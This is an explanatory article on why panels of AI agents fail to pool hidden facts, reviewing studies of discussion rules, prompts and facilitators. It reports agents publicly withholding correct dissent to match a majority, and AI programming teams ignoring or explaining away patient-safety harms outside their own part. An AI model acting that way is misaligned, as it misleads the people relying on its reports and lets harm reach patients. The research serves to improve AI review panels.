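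The researchers also gave three of the tasks to online groups of four people. Participants had up to 15 minutes to chat and earned a dollar for a correct answer, plus another if the whole group was right.

| | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at solving the tasks when it had all the facts, but worse at solving them by discussion. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The comparison covers only one model and three tasks, and people could write as much as they liked, so it doesn't show that people are generally better at pooling information.

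### Telling agents to share and making them share

On the same three tasks, Li, Naito and Shirado tried to find out where GPT-4.1 groups were losing the facts.

| Change to the discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Agents learn that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Agents have instructions to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One agent of the four has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
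| An extra agent summarises the discussion after each round | 10.0% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 96.7% |

Instructing the agents to share everything was not enough, as they answered only 46.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 96.7% with a procedure that put every fact into the discussion. Single agents that had all the facts but no discussion reached 73.3%, so discussion seems to have helped once the facts were shared.

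The summarising agent failed because it could only summarise what others had already said. A release board's secretary, as proposed earlier, would collect findings before the discussion, which is much closer to the procedure that reached 96.7%.

Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20, though a difference that size could be due to chance. Discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The larger groups had different tasks, only five for each size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size itself. Still, the sampling model predicts this pattern when every agent holds a necessary clue. If each clue had a 70% chance of being mentioned, all three would be mentioned in 34% of discussions and all seven in 8%.

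### Results for newer models

The newest models in that study date from 2025, and some later ones have done much better. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with eight rounds of ordinary discussion. Groups running Qwen3.8-27B scored 67.4%, and those running DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 71.5%.

However, Babu and colleagues report only 38.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash when agents spoke in a fixed order. Both studies used the same model and task collection, so differences in discussion rules or scoring probably explain much of the gap. A single HiddenBench score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would pool information on a developer's own panel.

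Models can also differ sharply on the same task. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on a hidden profile. Under the standard conditions, every agent running GPT-5.5 chose the best candidate, and no agent running Claude 4.6 Sonnet did. All the scores are multiples of a third, so each may come from a single group of three agents. None of these results covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

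### When a correct minority can win

Besides failing to mention facts, an agent may work out the right answer but hide it because the others disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues model this mathematically in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (September 2026).

In the model, each agent has a private answer and states a public one, after seeing what the others have stated. When the majority disagrees with an agent's private answer, one of two things happens:

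- With probability *c*, the agent withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability *a*.
- Otherwise it states its own answer. It may then reconsider, with a probability that rises with the share of the others who disagree and reaches *ρ* if they all do. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

Reconsidering can turn a wrong answer into a right one (at rate *ρr*) or a right answer into a wrong one (at rate *ρ*(1 − *r*)). The difference is the net correction rate:

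*γ* = *ρr* − *ρ*(1 − *r*) = *ρ*(2*r* − 1).

In a large team where nearly everybody is wrong, an agent with the right answer faces a majority against it. It keeps quiet with probability *c*, and if it does, it then abandons the right answer with probability *a*. On average, the correct minority therefore loses a fraction *c* × *a* of its members through withholding.

With probability 1 − *c* the agent speaks up. Suppose *q* colleagues see its statement. To each of them it is one dissenting voice in *q*, so each switches to the right answer with probability *ρr*/*q*, which adds up to *ρr* converts. But the agent may itself switch to the wrong answer, with probability *ρ*(1 − *r*), because everyone disagrees with it. Speaking up therefore gains the minority (1 − *c*) × *γ* members on balance. The minority grows if

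(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*,

which means that *c* must be below

*c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

Mansuri and colleagues give an example with *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, where the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, the minority gains 0.36 members per correct agent each round and loses 0.20, so the right answer spreads. If they withhold it 70% of the time, the minority gains 0.18 and loses 0.35, so the right answer dies out.

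Under the formula, publicly agreeing with the majority also does lasting damage only if it changes agents' private answers. If *a* is zero, the threshold is 1, and the right answer can spread as long as agents occasionally state it. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, *γ* is zero or less, and discussion can't correct a team that is nearly all wrong.

This threshold is most relevant to a lone objector. In a strict hidden profile, nobody starts with the right answer, so nobody has a correct objection to withhold, and the facts have to change the agents' minds. The model tracks answers but not facts. When the researchers compared it with real AI discussions, it underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority, and the recoveries it missed came when private clues reached the team.

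### Honesty, cohesion and reasoning

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on panels of five agents choosing between two job candidates. Zero to three agents per panel had enough information to see which candidate was better. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its private findings. Agents were also asked which candidate they would choose, and the others never saw their answers.

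Some agents received the instruction "State your honest answer even when it contradicts everyone else". Others were told that the team valued agreement and would judge them partly on cohesion. The honesty instruction reduced withholding, while the cohesion instruction increased it and made teams fail more often. An AI panel may have no ranks, but a developer can still create pressure to agree by briefly mentioning teamwork in the instructions.

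To check whether withholding caused the failures, the researchers controlled what agents said in public. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's, discussion brought almost no gain. When they published the agents' private answers instead, only GPT-4o mini improved. The other three models in this test already gave the same answers in public as in private, so asking them to be honest would have changed little.

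Many newer models reason before they answer by writing out intermediate steps. Even with the honesty instruction, these models withheld dissent at rates above their own thresholds, which were low because the models readily adopted the majority's answer. Turning reasoning off did not consistently change how often models withheld dissent, but all six models in that comparison corrected themselves more and gained more from discussion with reasoning off.

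The reasoning models also tended to reveal findings that supported their own answer, much as people prefer to discuss facts that support their choice. In most rounds counted as withholding, the revealed findings favoured the majority, so an agent that gave in and changed its answer may have been responding sensibly to one-sided evidence.

The experiment measured how much a group improved on its initial vote, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers shouldn't reason. A reviewer may need reasoning to recognise a fault in the first place. A developer could let each model reason while it tests, then require it to hand over all its findings, including those that count against its conclusion.

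### Choosing who speaks next

The largest reported gain from managing a discussion comes from Consilience, a system that decides after every message what should happen next. It asks the agents how likely they think each answer is, and checks whether they disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence. It then does one of four things:

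- It asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer.
- It asks that agent to explain the disagreement.
- It asks for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned.
- It calls on an agent that has said little.

The system can also test each of these on a copy of the discussion before choosing one, which no chair can do with people.

Babu and colleagues tested 12 models on HiddenBench. Accuracy averaged 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order and 83% with a version of Consilience that used simple fixed rules to pick the next step. Versions that used a trained network or a language model to pick it did slightly worse. Accuracy fell furthest when the researchers removed the step that calls on quiet agents.

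The comparison probably overstates Consilience's advantage a little. Agents learn from its questions that someone may hold an unmentioned fact, which they don't learn in HiddenBench's ordinary discussion. The scores also suggest that the researchers tested Consilience on 45 tasks but took the ordinary-discussion scores from all 65. Neither difference is likely to explain a gain of 57 percentage points.

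A more serious concern is that the result may not carry over to a review panel. The GPT-4o facilitator that called on quiet people got them to share more facts but did not improve their decisions. Calling on a quiet agent works well in HiddenBench because each agent typically has a single private clue that the answer depends on. An AI reviewer with 300 test conversations has to choose what to mention, and the reviewer who has spoken least may have nothing important to add.

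### Prompts about what the others may know

A simpler remedy is to add a few sentences to each agent's instructions. Ruan and colleagues asked agents to consider, before speaking, what the others might believe and what evidence they might have or lack. They suggested that agents use this assessment to ask a targeted question, supply missing evidence or revise a choice.

On HiddenBench, this prompt raised accuracy from 67.4% to 75.3% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 71.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models also improved on a second test, in which each agent could search only one website and the group had to combine the results. These are useful gains for a prompt that requires no extra model calls, but roughly a quarter of Qwen's HiddenBench answers and a fifth of DeepSeek's were still wrong.

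Chen and colleagues found that similar advice can backfire. When they told some agents to keep track of their teammates' states and maintain a shared understanding, accuracy on the hidden profile with limited communication fell from 100% to 0% for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6. These results may again come from single groups, so they prove little about how often this happens. Judging by the discussion logs, a plausible reason is that agents sometimes treated the advice as a call for politeness and settled on an early consensus.

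The difference in wording may explain why one prompt helped and the other did harm. Ruan and colleagues' prompt directed attention to evidence that a panel member might lack, whereas an instruction to maintain a shared understanding can sound like a request to agree. A developer should therefore test the exact prompt on panels, using facts the developer has hidden from some members, before relying on it.

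### Making one agent responsible

An AI team can also miss a problem that any member could have found, because each member leaves it to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had single agents and teams write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

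No software could do both. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so it had to catch at least 27. Even treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the software. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models on another task, so strength alone doesn't predict the problem.

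Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less often whether the finished system was safe, and when they noticed harm outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it or explain it away. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of it.

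The agents worked in a shared folder, so the safety lead could find the problem without drawing it out of a colleague, which means this wasn't a hidden profile. The researchers also treated the single agent's balance of safety and cost as the standard, though someone with a smaller budget might disagree with it. Still, the finding shows a weakness in dividing a review by subject. If one AI reviewer covers privacy and another covers planted instructions, both may fail to check whether an attacker could exploit the two faults together. A panel could give one reviewer access to all the logs and make it responsible for checking how faults combine.

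### Whether AI groups fail for the same reasons as people

AI groups and human groups both neglect unshared facts, but perhaps for different reasons. Forgetting explains many of the failures in Lightle and colleagues' experiments, where students worked from memory. It probably doesn't explain the failures in HiddenBench, where each agent's facts stay in its instructions. The agents also had no rival to beat or career to protect. Li, Naito and Shirado suspect that training rewards models for agreeable, coherent text but does little to reward looking for missing evidence.

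Preference-consistent evaluation may also affect AI agents differently than people. In Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, most people who had formed a misleading preference still chose wrongly when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 groups almost always chose correctly once every agent had disclosed its facts, even though nearly all the agents had voted wrongly beforehand.

This doesn't show that models are immune to their first impressions. HiddenBench's published discussion prompts don't show an agent how it voted, so it had no earlier choice to defend. The clues also rule options out, which makes them harder to play down than a candidate's good and bad points. But the result does suggest an option that human panels lack, since a developer can ask a model for a first verdict, store it, and then restart the model with the full list of findings and no record of what it chose.

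If the causes differ, evidence that a remedy works for one kind of panel doesn't show that it will work for the other. Protection from retaliation would do nothing for an AI reviewer, and the success of one dissenting agent in a group of GPT-4.1 agents is no reason to expect the same from a devil's advocate on a human board. Both kinds of panel still need to bring out every necessary fact.

### Giving every model the same file

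A developer can often avoid hidden profiles. If four AI reviewers have each tested a model, software can merge their logs and put the full text into every reviewer's instructions, so that no reviewer has information the others lack. Human specialists can exchange files too, but they may be too busy to read each other's logs in full.

The file needs to contain the findings, not just the verdicts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a case where one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, and no formula for combining the two estimates can show whether the right connector arrived. On a task of this kind, the best such formula gave 44 correct answers out of 60 for each of three models. When the agents passed on the underlying facts, a model that read them got all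 60 right.

A model that has a fact won't necessarily use it. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, a model received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and had to look up one entry. It was right 22 times out of 25. It got all 25 right when it could reason for longer, or when another agent first asked for the relevant entry. With 11 of the 12 models, groups using Consilience also did better than single agents that had all the facts, so bringing facts up one at a time may sometimes work better than presenting them all at once.

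Long reviews add another risk, because a model may work from a stored selection of earlier findings instead of the full record. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) concludes that an AI group's decision depends on the balance of evidence left in its memory. Neither keeping the rarest facts nor the most relevant ones was a safe rule. If the stored selection omits the leaked address, every reviewer will work from the same incomplete file, and their agreement will look reassuring when it shouldn't.

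Some facts can't go into a shared file. A confidentiality agreement may prevent one testing organisation from seeing another's results, and a human tester's unease may not be in any log. In those cases, a panel still has to get the information by asking questions.

When all the reviewers can be given the same file, the panel also serves a different purpose. Its members can then offer second opinions but no new facts, and if they are copies of one model, even their second opinions may add little. Before using a discussion among AI reviewers, a developer should check whether it does better than a single model that has read the whole file.
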